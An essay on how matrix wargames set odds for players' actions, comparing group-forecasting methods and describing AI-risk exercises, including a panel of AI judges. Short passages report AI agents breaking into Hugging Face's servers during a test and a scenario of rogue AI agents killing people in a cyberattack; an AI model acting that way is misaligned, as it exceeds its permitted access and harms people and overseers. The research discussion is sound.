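Suppose seven people each think that the regulator has a 70 per cent chance of getting the laboratory's logs. One of them then remembers that the laboratory deletes its logs after thirty days. Suppose this fact should lower the chance to 37 per cent. If he writes down 37 without telling the others, the mean falls to 65.3 per cent and the median stays at 70. If he tells them and they believe him, everyone's estimate falls to 37 per cent.

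The loss is greater when several people each know something different. Suppose a second participant knows that a court recently delayed a similar order, and a third knows that the only employee able to export the logs has resigned. If the three obstacles are unrelated and each divides the odds by four, someone who knew about all of them would put the chance at 3.5 per cent. But each of the three participants knows about only one obstacle, so they write 37 and the other four write 70. The mean is 55.9 and the median is still 70. Neither could come close to 3.5, because the lowest estimate is 37. The facilitator could extremize the average, but couldn't tell from the numbers alone how far to move it or in which direction.

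In Mouat's method, players can share these facts because they argue openly before choosing their cards. The method's success depends on whether the players with unusual knowledge mention it during the argument.

### Facts that groups fail to mention

Psychologists have found that people in group discussions often don't share information that only they have. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) simulated a political caucus in which students read descriptions of candidates alone and then chose one as a group. When every member had all the information, groups chose the best candidate 83 per cent of the time. In other groups, each member received only part of the information, and that part made the best candidate look worse than a rival, although the members together had enough to see that he was better. These groups tended to choose the candidate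 most members had preferred before they talked.

Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile. In a simplified version with three people, candidate A has four strengths and candidate B has three. Everyone knows all of B's strengths and one of A's, and each person also knows one of A's strengths that the others don't. Each person therefore knows of three strengths for B and two for A, and prefers B. If they pooled what they knew, they would see that A has more strengths than B.

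A fact that only one person knows is less likely to come up in discussion than one that everyone knows, partly because fewer people can mention it. Suppose each of seven participants has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning any fact he or she knows, independently of the others. If all seven know a fact, the chance that at least one mentions it is 1 − 0.7⁷, or 92 per cent. If only one person knows it, the chance is 30 per cent. The chance that all three obstacles to getting the logs come up, when each is known to only one person, is 0.3³, or less than 3 per cent.

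*Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* (Lightle, Kagel and Arkes, 2008) lists two further causes from earlier research. People may have too much information to remember, and they remember best the facts that support the option they already prefer. The second could be particularly strong in a matrix game, because players have spent several turns trying to make their own side succeed.

Hidden profiles are not an argument for private estimates, although they are sometimes used as one. If the three people voted without talking, they would all choose B. Discussion gives them a chance to correct the mistake, but groups in the experiments often miss it. The group needs a better way of getting people to mention what only they know.

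Groups may overlook fewer unshared facts if they can be persuaded that their task has a demonstrably correct answer. Stasser and Stewart (1992) tested this idea in *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* by giving students a murder mystery to discuss. Some groups believed that they had enough evidence to solve it, while others believed that they didn't and would have to make a judgement. Players in a matrix game know that their task has no demonstrably correct answer, so a facilitator may need to ask for unshared facts directly, with a question such as "Does anyone know something about these logs that nobody has mentioned?" The matrix game's request for arguments against an action may already help, since it gives an objector a reason to look for a fact that the proposer left out.

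### Structured methods compared with meetings

Researchers have compared several methods directly on questions with known answers. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, summarised their 1999 review of the Delphi method. Delphi panels were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and less accurate in one, with two ties and one study whose result depended on the task. They were more accurate than simple averages of private estimates in twelve studies and less accurate in two, with two ties.

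The second result is weaker evidence than it seems that people estimate more accurately when they exchange information than when they work alone. Only five of the twelve favourable studies reported a significant improvement, and two of those five may have analysed the same data. In five others, Delphi was better more often than not, or by an amount that could have been chance, and in the last two it was better only under certain conditions. Counting studies also gives a small experiment the same weight as a large one and ignores how much more accurate the better method was.

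The comparison with meetings depends on which studies one counts. Graefe and Armstrong (2010), in *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, left out two papers that did not measure accuracy on numerical questions, which changed the tally of studies from 5–1 to 3–1.

They then ran their own experiment with 227 students in 44 groups, most with four to six members. Eleven groups used each of the four methods. In the meetings, the students discussed the questions and agreed on answers. In the nominal groups, they wrote private estimates, discussed them and then wrote new ones. The Delphi groups exchanged estimates and comments anonymously by computer over two rounds. The remaining groups used a prediction market, in which people trade contracts whose final value depends on the right answer, so the market price serves as the group's estimate.

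All the groups answered the same ten questions. Each question asked for a percentage and gave an earlier figure as a starting point. For example, one gave the percentage of Americans who were 65 or older in 1900, which was 4.1 per cent, and asked for the percentage in 2000.

| Method | Average error, in points | Questions on which it clearly differed from meetings |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 5.62 | Better on 2 |
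| Nominal group | 5.92 | Better on 1, worse on 1 |
| Prediction market | 7.07 | Worse on 3 |
| Meeting | 7.21 | |

The overall differences between the methods were not statistically significant, but with only eleven groups per method, the experiment could easily have missed a modest advantage. Among the three structured methods, only Delphi was significantly more accurate overall than the mean of the group's first private estimates.

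Graefe and Armstrong thought that their design favoured meetings. The students had no superiors to defer to, and they mostly knew the same things, so a structured method had little special knowledge to bring out. *Prediction Markets versus Alternative Methods*, a thesis with a similar laboratory experiment, found that markets were particularly valuable when several members of a group had valid information. A game with a deputy minister, an engineer and a lawyer has both the hierarchy and the separate knowledge that the students lacked.

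The students also rated their experience, which matters for wargames because players have to accept the odds before a dice roll decides the outcome. Nominal groups got the best ratings in seven of eight categories. People in meetings enjoyed working together but had the least confidence in their group's answers. Delphi participants had the most confidence in theirs, although they also reported the most disagreement. Players may therefore still trust a group's figure when the cards show that they disagree.

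### What happens to the estimates when people talk

Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014), in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, tested the effect of a short discussion between two private estimates. Students at the University of Pennsylvania answered sixteen questions, such as how many Americans have a pet and how tall the tallest building is. Some answered each question twice without contact with other students. The others worked in groups of eight to ten. They saw each other's first answers and chatted online for ninety seconds before answering again in private. Each condition had 92 to 96 students.

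The students who worked alone did not improve on any question. Those who chatted made significantly smaller errors the second time on twelve of the sixteen questions, whether the experimenters paid them for their own accuracy or for their group's. Unlike the students in Lorenz's experiment, they did not become consistently more confident.

Gürçay and colleagues concluded that the benefit of sharing information outweighed the harm from making people's errors more alike. They also reanalysed Lorenz's data with their own measure and tests and found that social influence had helped there too. But their main tests compared individual students' errors, which can shrink without any improvement in the group's estimate, as Lorenz's team had pointed out in its reply to Farrell. A test of the groups' medians would have been more useful to a facilitator.

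There is some evidence that the combined figures could also have improved. On twelve of the sixteen questions, the most accurate member of each group changed their answer less than the others did, and on all sixteen the least accurate member changed theirs more. This pattern can improve a group's mean. But part of it is unavoidable, because someone with an extreme answer has further to move even if everyone moves the same fraction of the way towards the middle.

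Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, measured combined estimates from 5,180 audience members at a TEDx event in Buenos Aires. A speaker read out eight questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, and gave people twenty seconds to write down each answer. Participants then formed groups of five, with a sixth person as note-taker, and had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of the questions. Finally, everyone answered all eight questions again alone.

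Complete records survived for 280 groups, which had 1,400 members in total. The average of just four groups' agreed answers had an error 49 per cent smaller than the average of all 1,400 people's first answers. On the questions that nobody had discussed, answering a second time reduced the error of the combined estimate by less than 3 per cent.

But the agreed answer of a single group was no better than the average of its five members' first answers, and two groups' answers were no better than the average of ten people's. Discussion had reduced the error that the groups had in common, but it had also made them differ more from one another. For the average of several groups:

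squared error = (shared error)² + (variance between groups)/(number of groups)

Suppose people's first estimates are all 10 points too high, plus independent personal errors with a standard deviation of 20 points. The mean of five such estimates has a variance of 80. Suppose that discussion reduces the shared error to 6 points but raises the variance between groups to 200. The typical errors, in points, are then:

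| Groups of five | Average of first private estimates | Average of agreed answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.4 | 15.4 |
| 2 | 11.8 | 11.7 |
| 4 | 11.0 | 9.3 |
| Unlimited | 10.0 | 6.0 |

These invented numbers reproduce the pattern in Buenos Aires. A single group gains no accuracy by agreeing, two groups are about as accurate whether or not they talk, and four groups that talk are more accurate than any number of people who don't. A matrix game with one table of players corresponds to the first row. Organizers of an event with twenty or more people could split them into four tables to discuss an important action, then combine the tables' estimates.

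The experience of professional wargamers also supports splitting people up. Downes-Martin and colleagues limited their teams to eight because they had observed over many years that additional people take up time without contributing much. Instead of larger teams, they recommended parallel teams working on either the same question or complementary ones. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, a 2026 preprint on the related problem of judging debates used to supervise AI systems, used panels of three or four human judges to keep the procedure efficient, and cites earlier research in which even small groups showed collective intelligence. If the contrast in its title holds more widely, adding discussion would help a panel of weaker AI models less than it would help a panel of people.

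It is less certain how the groups in Buenos Aires reached their answers in their one minute of discussion. Navajas and colleagues simulated seven simple rules, such as taking the median or following the most confident member, and the groups' real answers were more accurate than those produced by any of the rules. They then repeated the experiment with 100 students and asked how each group had reached agreement. Sharing arguments and reasoning together got the highest average rating, 7.7 out of 10. Following whoever sounded confident came second, at between 6 and 7, while averaging the members' estimates got between 3.5 and 5. These ratings are the students' own accounts, and they may prefer to remember reasoning together rather than giving in.

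### Why the results differ

The experiments seem to contradict each other partly because people in them exchanged different things and the researchers measured different results.

| Experiment | What people exchanged | Group size | Did they have to agree? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz and colleagues | Numbers | 12 | No | Group's estimate not significantly better |
| Graefe and Armstrong, Delphi | Numbers and written comments | Mostly 4 to 6 | No | Better than the mean of first estimates |
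| Graefe and Armstrong, nominal groups | Numbers and spoken reasons | Mostly 4 to 6 | Yes, then private estimates | Little better than the mean of first estimates |
| Gürçay and colleagues | Numbers and typed reasons | 8 to 10 | No | Individuals better on 12 of 16 questions |
| Navajas and colleagues | Spoken reasons | 5 | Yes, then private estimates | One group no better, four groups much better |

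Reading other people's reasons seems to improve forecasts more than seeing their numbers does. In a 1996 experiment, Rowe and Wright had some people revise their forecasts after seeing the group's averages, others after reading the group's reasons, and others with no feedback. Those who read reasons changed their forecasts the least, but their changes tended to be towards the truth, and they improved the most. People in the other two conditions changed their forecasts more, but did not tend to become more accurate. Lorenz's students saw only numbers, so his experiment is weak evidence about a discussion in which an engineer can explain why she thinks the logs are gone.

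The type of question also matters, and the evidence on this is the least helpful to wargamers. In nearly all the experiments, participants answered questions about facts that could be looked up, whereas players in a matrix game judge whether a single fictional event will happen. Rowe and Wright describe two studies that suggest this difference may affect accuracy. Parenté and colleagues (1984) found that Delphi panels became more accurate over several rounds at predicting when an event would happen, but not at predicting whether it would. Brockhoff (1975) found that Delphi was more accurate than discussion on almanac questions but less accurate on forecasts, although the forecasts may just have been harder.

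Participants also need to know something worth sharing. Jolson and Rossow (1971) questioned panels of computing staff and naval personnel over several rounds. The panels became more accurate on questions in their own field and less accurate on questions outside it. In an exercise on an unprecedented AI incident, a facilitator can expect discussion to help more with how a laboratory stores its logs, which somebody in the room may know, than with how a new kind of AI agent will behave.

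Group size appears to matter less, at least in Delphi panels. Brockhoff compared panels of five, seven, nine and eleven people, and Boje and Murnighan (1982) compared groups of three, seven and eleven. Neither study found a clear difference in accuracy.

A facilitator who only needs a number has little reason to make people agree. In Buenos Aires, the average of people's private second answers was more accurate overall than the average of the answers their groups had agreed on, though this varied with the question. People seem to have kept some useful knowledge that their group's answer left out. Private estimates after the discussion also show how much disagreement remains, which an agreed answer hides.

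An experiment can show what discussion adds only if people record their estimates before they talk. Graefe and Armstrong's meetings produced less accurate estimates than their Delphi groups, but the students in the meetings didn't write down a first estimate. We therefore can't tell whether talking made their estimates more or less accurate, or changed them at all.

### Estimating before and after the argument

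Most of these experiments use a sequence that researchers call estimate-talk-estimate. People make a private estimate, discuss the question and then make another private estimate, and the organisers combine the second set. Mouat's players estimate only after the discussion, so nobody knows what they would have estimated without hearing the argument.

In a matrix game, a facilitator could use estimate-talk-estimate as follows:

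1. The acting player says what the action is and what measurable effect it should have, without giving reasons or odds.
2. Everyone writes down a private estimate and a reason for it.
3. The players argue for and against the action. The facilitator brings in any written reason that nobody has mentioned, without naming its author.
4. Everyone chooses a card in silence, and the facilitator combines these second estimates.
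5. The organisers keep both sets for the report.

The written reasons are meant to bring out the unshared information in a hidden profile. Someone who would not interrupt a deputy minister to say that logs are deleted after 30 days may still write it on a slip of paper. Rowe and Wright recommend collecting anonymous reasons from everyone on a Delphi panel, not just those with extreme estimates, because two people may give the same number for different reasons.

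The second estimate lets the group revise the odds after learning a new fact. In the regulator example, the original cards were 10, 30, 50, 70, 70, 70 and 90, and the group heard about the deleted logs only after it had voted. If they had voted again, the participants might have shown 10, 10, 30, 30, 30, 50 and 70. The median would have fallen from 70 to 30, and the regulator's roll of 62 would have failed.

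Comparing the two sets also shows how the discussion changed people's estimates. If everyone moves towards 30 after hearing about the logs, the organisers can check the fact and decide whether the change was sensible. They have grounds to suspect deference to rank if everyone moves towards the deputy minister's estimate without being given a new reason. Wright and Rowe, in *Group-based judgmental forecasting*, conclude that people are most likely to be right to change their minds after a discussion when the group is varied and protects minority opinions.

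The sequence has drawbacks. People tend to give their own judgement too much weight, so someone who has written down a number may become attached to it. First estimates may also be poor, because participants make them before hearing any argument about what the order involves, but this does little harm if the facilitator uses only the second set to decide the outcome.

A first estimate and a short extra discussion might add only two minutes to each action, since the groups in Buenos Aires talked for one minute and Gürçay's students for ninety seconds. In a game with six actors and six turns, that would add 72 minutes. Facilitators who don't have that time can keep Mouat's sequence and ask for new cards only when someone with an outlying estimate turns out to know something important.

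The IDEA protocol uses the same sequence. The quality of group judgements in its tests with experts is encouraging, but the tests don't establish how much the sequence contributes. In Burgman's workshops, for example, every group estimated, talked and estimated again, so there were no groups that only talked or only estimated to compare them with.

### The missing trial in matrix games

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned human players to different adjudication methods in the same matrix game. Mouat bases his preference for private estimates on his experience running games and on research into other kinds of judgement. Epstein's experiments with the method used AI systems instead of a human panel. Jones wrote in her 2025 slides that she had yet to see games capture their players' uncertainty or account for when the wisdom of crowds helps.

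A trial is difficult because the actions in a game have no correct probabilities, but experimenters could get around this by planting a hidden profile in the players' briefings. All players would receive the same basic facts about the laboratory, plus one fact each that nobody else had. A separate panel would read all the facts and estimate the regulator's chance of getting the logs. The experimenters would then randomly assign tables of players to an umpire, open discussion, Mouat's cards or estimate-talk-estimate, and see which method produced estimates closest to the panel's.

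Such a trial would need many tables, because each table produces only one combined estimate per action. If the estimates from tables using the same method have a standard deviation of 10 points, the experimenters would need about 25 tables per method for an 80 per cent chance of detecting an 8-point difference between two methods. With seven players at each table, that means 175 people per method, or 700 for all four. Having each table judge several unrelated actions would reduce the number needed, provided that a table's errors on one action were largely independent of its errors on the others.

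## Honest estimates and what the numbers refer to

Private cards protect a junior engineer who disagrees with a deputy minister, but they also protect a player who submits a number he doesn't believe. In open discussion, someone who calls a plan hopeless has to give a reason, and the others can question it. A player who submits a secret estimate doesn't have to explain it, so secrecy removes accountability along with the pressure to agree.

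### How a player gains by shading an estimate

Suppose one of the three people who showed 70 in the regulator example plays the laboratory. He thinks the order has a 70 per cent chance of success, but he wants it to fail, so he shows 10 instead. The cards are now 10, 10, 30, 50, 70, 70 and 90, the median falls from 70 to 50, and the regulator's roll of 62 fails. Nobody can prove he cheated, because another participant had an honest reason to show 10.

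Mouat calls this "voting for themselves" and asks facilitators to take great care to prevent it. He reminds players that the aim is to develop a story and learn from it, not to win at all costs. That reminder may be enough among colleagues on a training day. It is less likely to work on players who also have something to gain outside the game, such as a company representative who would like the final report to say that voluntary measures succeed.

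Mouat demands that players step back from their roles before they give an estimate, which conflicts with his advice on casting. He wants organisers to choose people who suit their parts, and players to imagine themselves as the actor rather than just consider what the actor would do. In a game with six actors and six turns, a player may have to drop the role and resume it 36 times. Even an honest player probably believes the reasons she has just given for why her plan will work. The facilitator can help by asking for an estimate "as yourself, not as the regulator".

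### Keeping interested players from setting the odds

Mouat suggests that the facilitator may need to bar players from voting on their own arguments and watch those in direct competition. Barring the proposer loses little knowledge, because the others have already heard her reasons. But if her rivals can still vote, the odds will tend to be too low, so the facilitator should bar them too. That can leave very few voters. Mouat's standard cast has two main opponents, a supporter for each, and two other actors with their own aims, so barring both opponents and both supporters leaves only two voters.

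Organisers can avoid this by having a panel of people who play no actor make the estimates. They hear the same arguments and have nothing to win in the game. But organisers have to find at least five or so suitable people, and observers may have interests of their own, especially if they work for the sponsor. Players may also come to see the panel as an umpire. A compromise is to use the panel's figure for the dice and collect the players' cards only for the record. If the laboratory player's estimates are usually 20 percentage points below the panel's for the regulator's actions but close to the panel's for everything else, the facilitator has a reason to speak to him.

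Using the median helps with a different kind of dishonesty. A participant may believe the chance is 30 per cent and want the dice to reflect that. If the facilitator takes the mean, the participant can lower it from 55.7 to 52.9 by showing 10 instead of 30, so she has a reason to exaggerate. With the median, showing 10 changes nothing, and showing a number above the median could only move the result further from what she believes, so she does best by showing her honest estimate.

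The laboratory's player wants the order to fail, whatever its true chance, and the median gives less protection against him. His false card lowered the median by 20 points but would have lowered the mean by only 8.6. If a second person who believed 70 had also shown 10, the median would have dropped to 30. Organisers who expect serious rivalry would do better to use non-players' estimates, or at least leave out both sides' cards, than to rely on the median.

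### Scores that reward honesty

Another approach is to reward accuracy in a way that gives people an incentive to be honest, as the certainty quiz in Jones's slides does. People state their certainty as a number from 5 to 10, representing a probability of 50 to 100 per cent, and their score depends on both that number and whether their answer is right. The last column of the table gives the average score of someone who is really 70 per cent sure.

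| Stated certainty | Score if right | Score if wrong | Average score at 70% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 9 | −11 | 3 |
| 7 | 16 | −24 | 4 |
| 8 | 21 | −39 | 3 |
| 9 | 24 | −56 | 0 |
| 10 | 25 | −75 | −5 |

Someone who says 7 has a 70 per cent chance of gaining 16 points and a 30 per cent chance of losing 24, for an average of 0.7 × 16 − 0.3 × 24 = 4 points. Every other answer has a lower average. Someone who claims to be certain gains 25 points most of the time but loses 75 the rest of the time, which more than cancels the gains.

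The same holds for any level of certainty. If p is the stated probability and q is the person's real one, the average score is:

25 − 100q(1 − q) − 100(p − q)²

Only the last term depends on what the person says, and it is zero when p equals q. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule. The heavy penalty for confident mistakes is essential. If a wrong answer lost only as many points as a right one earned, someone 70 per cent sure would average 10 points by saying 10 but only 6.4 by saying 7.

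The way organisers award prizes can encourage dishonest estimates even when the scoring rule is proper. If two people are both 70 per cent sure of the same answer, and one says 7 while the other says 10, the one who exaggerates gets the higher score 70 per cent of the time. A prize for the top score therefore encourages gambling, so organisers should reward each point instead. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) proves that the scoring rule on Good Judgment Open and several related forecasting sites was not proper. Competition can also discourage people from sharing what they know, which would be particularly harmful in a matrix game. *Better scoring rules* (Sempere, 2022) proposes three rules that reward forecasters for collaborating.

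None of these rules can score an estimate about a fictional laboratory, because there is no fact about whether it would have opened its logs. The dice can't supply one, because the group's own estimate sets their odds. Scoring players against the dice would reward them for predicting the group's figure, even when they disagree with it. Suppose a participant believes that the order has a 30 per cent chance of success and correctly expects the group's figure to be 70. The dice will make the order succeed 70 per cent of the time, so under the quiz's formula she would gain an average of 4 points by showing 70 and lose an average of 12 by showing 30.

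### Predicting another group's answer

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, proposed a method that deliberately rewards forecasters for predicting other forecasters' estimates. Organisers divide forecasters with strong records into separate groups, and each person earns more the closer their forecast is to the other group's median. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15*, if everyone expects everyone else to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to converge on. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) recommended the method for questions about human extinction, which the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament later asked.

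The method also allows people to agree on a low-effort answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters estimating how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They could all say 0, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after careful work, and in each case no forecaster would gain by being the only one to change their answer. To rule out the low-effort answers, Karger and colleagues assume that at least one forecaster always works hard and that the others know it.

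They tested the method on 1,284 people recruited online, who answered ten questions on matters such as the price of oil later that month. They told one randomly chosen group that its score would depend on the real outcomes, another that it would depend on how close its answers were to those of a panel of superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments), and a third that accuracy would not affect its pay. On the main measure, the first two groups were about equally accurate and both beat the third. On a measure that also covered participants' high and low estimates, the group scored on real outcomes did slightly better. This is good evidence that people try to be accurate when asked to predict the answers of a panel known for its accuracy, but a second table of wargamers has no such reputation.

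The main objection is that the method rewards conformity. Suppose the game's briefing suggests that the order has a 70 per cent chance, while one participant's experience suggests 30. She trusts both equally, so she believes 50. The other participants have read the same briefing, and her best guess is that their own experience suggests 50 on average. If they answer honestly, she should expect them to say about 60, halfway between 70 and 50, so she does best by answering 60. But if they adjust their answers in the same way, she should expect 65, and further rounds of adjustment raise this to 67.5 and then closer to 70. If people care only about the reward, everyone ends up repeating the briefing's 70, and nobody learns anything from her experience.

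The mathematical model in the preprint avoids this problem by assuming that all the forecasters' evidence is separate. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that a forecaster with private information may have a reason to ignore it, and they recommend large teams to counter this. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10 per cent chance of finding the same fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5 per cent, compared with 48 per cent for a table of seven. The participant who suspects that the laboratory deletes its logs might therefore do better by leaving his suspicion out of his estimate.

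Karger and colleagues also had two teams of experienced forecasters predict each other's estimates of how thirteen policies would affect COVID-19 deaths in the United States. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83, but agreement did not ensure accuracy. The forecasters expected about 280,000 deaths in 2020 without any new policy, and the actual number was just under 379,000. In a survey afterwards, 7 of 19 forecasters said they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief, though they put the average difference at only 15 per cent. Seven said they had treated their own team's median as a good guide to the other team's, even if it was inaccurate. For a single table of players with different knowledge, reciprocal scoring would probably do more harm than good.

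### What 70 per cent means inside a game

An estimate in a matrix game is the chance that an action succeeds given everything that has already happened in the story. It is not a forecast that the action or the situation leading to it will happen. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a serious AI incident next year, a 30 per cent chance that the government would respond by letting a regulator demand logs, and a 70 per cent chance that the laboratory would then obey. The chance of the whole sequence is 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 2.1 per cent. A newspaper that reported a 70 per cent chance of a laboratory handing over its logs would leave out the two least likely steps.

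The estimate also assumes that the regulator has given the order, even if a real one would not have. Real regulators may issue orders mainly when they expect companies to obey, so the success rate of real orders could be higher than the chance that this one succeeds. Karger and colleagues describe a similar problem in estimating the effect of a mask mandate. Governments are more likely to impose a mandate when many people are dying, so a forecaster might expect more deaths with one than without, even if she thinks that mandates save lives. The researchers ask forecasters to assume that the policy takes effect immediately and that everything else stays the same. A facilitator can word an action in the same way.

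The estimates are also conditional on earlier dice rolls. If the government's emergency law passed on a lucky roll, every later estimate depends on that roll. It would be accurate to report that, after the incident and the new law, seven participants' median estimate of the chance of the order was 70 per cent. According to Burns and colleagues, participants at the Naval War College's forum agreed that adjudication should produce plausible outcomes rather than predictive ones, and the political scientist Reid Pauly warned against using wargame outcomes as predictions.

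### What role-play can predict

Mouat nevertheless says he is continually surprised by the predictive power of matrix games, and he relies on Green and Armstrong's research on role-play. *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) compared three ways of predicting how eight real conflicts ended, including a pay dispute, a takeover battle and a quarrel between Iraq and Syria over the water of the Euphrates. Some students role-played the parties to the conflict, other students used only their judgement, and experts in game theory made their own predictions. All chose from a short list of possible decisions.

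The role-players were right 62 per cent of the time. The game theorists and the students using their judgement were both right 31 per cent of the time, barely better than the 28 per cent expected from choosing at random. The most common role-play result was correct for seven of the eight conflicts. Armstrong argued in *Assessing Game Theory* (2002) that the design of Green's first study had some biases, but that they favoured game theory. In his thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, Green also tested experts who used no formal method, and they were right about one time in three. Experts who worked from similar past conflicts in a structured way were right 45 per cent of the time.

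Green acknowledges that eight conflicts is a small sample and that he can't show they are representative. He also compiled six of the eight lists of decisions after the conflicts had ended, when it was easier to know which options belonged on them. The game theorists may not have built formal models, so the study compares role-players with the theorists' judgement rather than with game theory itself.

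Repeated runs of the role-play also matter. The result of seven out of eight combines at least ten runs of each conflict, whereas most matrix games are played once. Mouat recommends basing predictions on several games. People may also not act in a game as they would in the real situation. Pauly found that senior officials in Cold War games were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, but a member of his audience suggested that the players may not have wanted their colleagues to see them as warmongers.

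Green tested whether role-play predicts people's decisions, not whether role-players can estimate an action's chance of success. His results support letting players decide what their own actors do. If someone is playing the laboratory's director, the group doesn't need to estimate whether the director will obey. Mouat considers it a common error to argue that another player's actor agrees to something when the facilitator can ask that player. The cards are for matters that no player controls, such as whether a court delays the order or whether the logs still exist. Green's research gives no reason to trust role-players' estimates of those matters.

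### Whether matrix games only collect opinions

If the numbers are neither forecasts nor scored for accuracy, a critic can say a matrix game only collects opinions and makes them look scientific. Mouat warns that a senior figure may accuse the organisers of "just making things up", and he admits there is little academic research on the games. In his Naval War College talk, *Leaving the Matrix Behind*, Jeremy Sepinsky accepts much of the criticism but defends the method. He argues that wargames exist mainly to help players create a shared story, and that people should believe the story only as far as they trust its authors. He considers this good enough when a topic is too new for anyone to know what a detailed model should contain, or when there is no time to build one.

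This is a reasonable defence of using opinions, but it makes the choice of participants crucial. The defence also applies to every form of adjudication, since an umpire's ruling is one person's opinion and a printed table reflects its designer's opinions. Sepinsky wanted experts to debate an outcome and compromise, and he thought confidence should grow with their number and knowledge. Compromise produces a single story more easily than private cards do, but it hides disagreement.

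Defenders of private estimates can also reply that the procedure is valuable even if the numbers are inaccurate. Everyone has the same say under a rule the facilitator announced in advance, so players have less reason to blame a failed action on an umpire's preferences. But fairness alone can't justify the cards, because tossing a coin for every action would be just as fair and much faster. The players must also believe that a well-argued action gets better odds than a foolish one.

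A ministry can also use a record of disagreement to decide what to investigate, whoever turns out to be right, but only if the players gave honest estimates. If the low cards in a split vote all came from players on the laboratory's side, the split may show only that those players wanted the order to fail. Organisers should therefore count the cards of players with a stake in an action separately from everyone else's.

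## Exercises on AI risks and incidents

Private estimates could decide contested actions in an exercise about AI, but the organisers of two well-documented series chose other methods. In Intelligence Rising, a game about the race to build advanced AI, a facilitator judges the players' actions. In the Day After AGI exercises of RAND, an American research organisation, the designers write the course of events beforehand. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, often defined as AI that can do any intellectual task as well as a person.)

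### Facilitators and scripts

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games of Intelligence Rising that three facilitators ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Players form teams representing governments and technology companies. Each turn, every team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort without knowing what the others have chosen. The facilitator then resolves all the actions at once, using scores for each team's budget and its soft, hard and cyber power, but still decides much on the spot.

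The game hides the teams' choices from each other, but the rules Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe include no step in which players estimate an action's chance of success. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* mentions cards and dice on the table but doesn't say who sets the odds.

The facilitators sometimes ruled differently, for example on attempts to nationalise a company or on how safe an advanced AI system was. A ruling on safety could easily decide how a game about AI risk ends. The facilitators had also helped design the game, and they acknowledge that they push its stories in particular directions. One lesson they draw is that rivals struggle to cooperate and usually do so only when governments step in. This may be true outside the game, but it may also reflect how the three facilitators ruled on players' attempts to cooperate.

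To draw these lessons, each of the three facilitators first wrote a list of answers alone. They then sorted the answers into groups in a session led by a colleague who had not run any of the games. They note that their answers were still not independent, because they had been comparing experiences for years.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of one Day After AGI scenario. In each two-hour run, 11 to 14 people play the committee of senior officials that advises the US president on national security. In the first turn, a huge cyberattack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading around the world. The players discuss what to do while notetakers record the conversation. The designers wrote both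 turns in advance, so nobody has to decide whether a recommended action works, and the procedure includes neither dice nor private estimates.

The players still had to judge one probability, which was how likely each suspect was to be behind the attack. They discussed this in all four runs, and their preferred responses depended on the answer. They thought an attack by China would call for military preparations, while one by a rogue AI agent would call for rapid cooperation with China, and they doubted that the United States could do both.

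Private estimates would suit this question well. Before the discussion, each player could write down the chances that China, terrorists, an AI agent or somebody else was responsible. The players learn the answer in the second turn, so the organisers could score the estimates with a proper scoring rule. However, the scores would partly reflect how well players guess what the designers had in mind, because the exercise's name, Day After AGI, gives them a good reason to suspect an AI.

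First estimates would also help reveal status effects, because the groups differed greatly in rank. The fourth run had three current or former senior officials and eight current or former government staff. The third had no senior officials, and nine of its twelve players were junior analysts. Notes of a discussion can't show whether the eight staff members agreed with the senior officials or just didn't contradict them.

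### A blind panel of AI judges

Epstein compared private estimates with other methods of adjudication in an AI exercise, but both the players and the judges were software. The exercise was about the July 2026 incident in which AI agents taking an OpenAI test broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It deals mainly with what investigators could prove afterwards, and its seven roles include the laboratory, the investigators, a regulator and the next generation of AI agents. Epstein had different adjudicators rule on the same 378 scripted actions, 42 from each of nine games, with the same dice rolls.

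In the original games, a rulebook converted the player's claimed chance of success into the total needed on a twenty-sided die. It then added a bonus to the roll, based on the number of arguments for and against the action and on the player's resources. In Epstein's example, a player claims a 60 per cent chance, so the total needed is 9, and the bonus is 2. The player rolls 10, and the bonus brings the total to 12, so the action succeeds. When Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro ruled on the same action without the rulebook, it required 12 and gave no bonus, so the same roll failed.

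Epstein replaced the rulebook in three ways. In the first, a single AI judge adjusted the rulebook's figures. In the second, a single AI judge set the figures from scratch. In the third, four AI judges from different developers each ruled without seeing the others' rulings, and the median of their four estimates of the chance of success became the panel's ruling. He ran one of the judges, Anthropic's Opus 5, both through plain requests and inside an agent program that adds its own instructions and tools.

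| Adjudicator | Correlation between claimed odds and total needed | Successes out of 378 | Outcomes that differ from the rulebook's | Outcomes that changed in a second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rulebook | −1.00 | 271 | 0 | 0% |
| Gemini, adjusting the rulebook | −0.93 | 279 | 18 | 6.1% |
| Opus in an agent program, adjusting the rulebook | −0.65 | 258 | 19 | 2.9% |
| Opus by plain request, adjusting the rulebook | −0.60 | 265 | 20 | not measured |
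| Opus in an agent program, judging freely | −0.41 | 280 | 47 | 15.9% |
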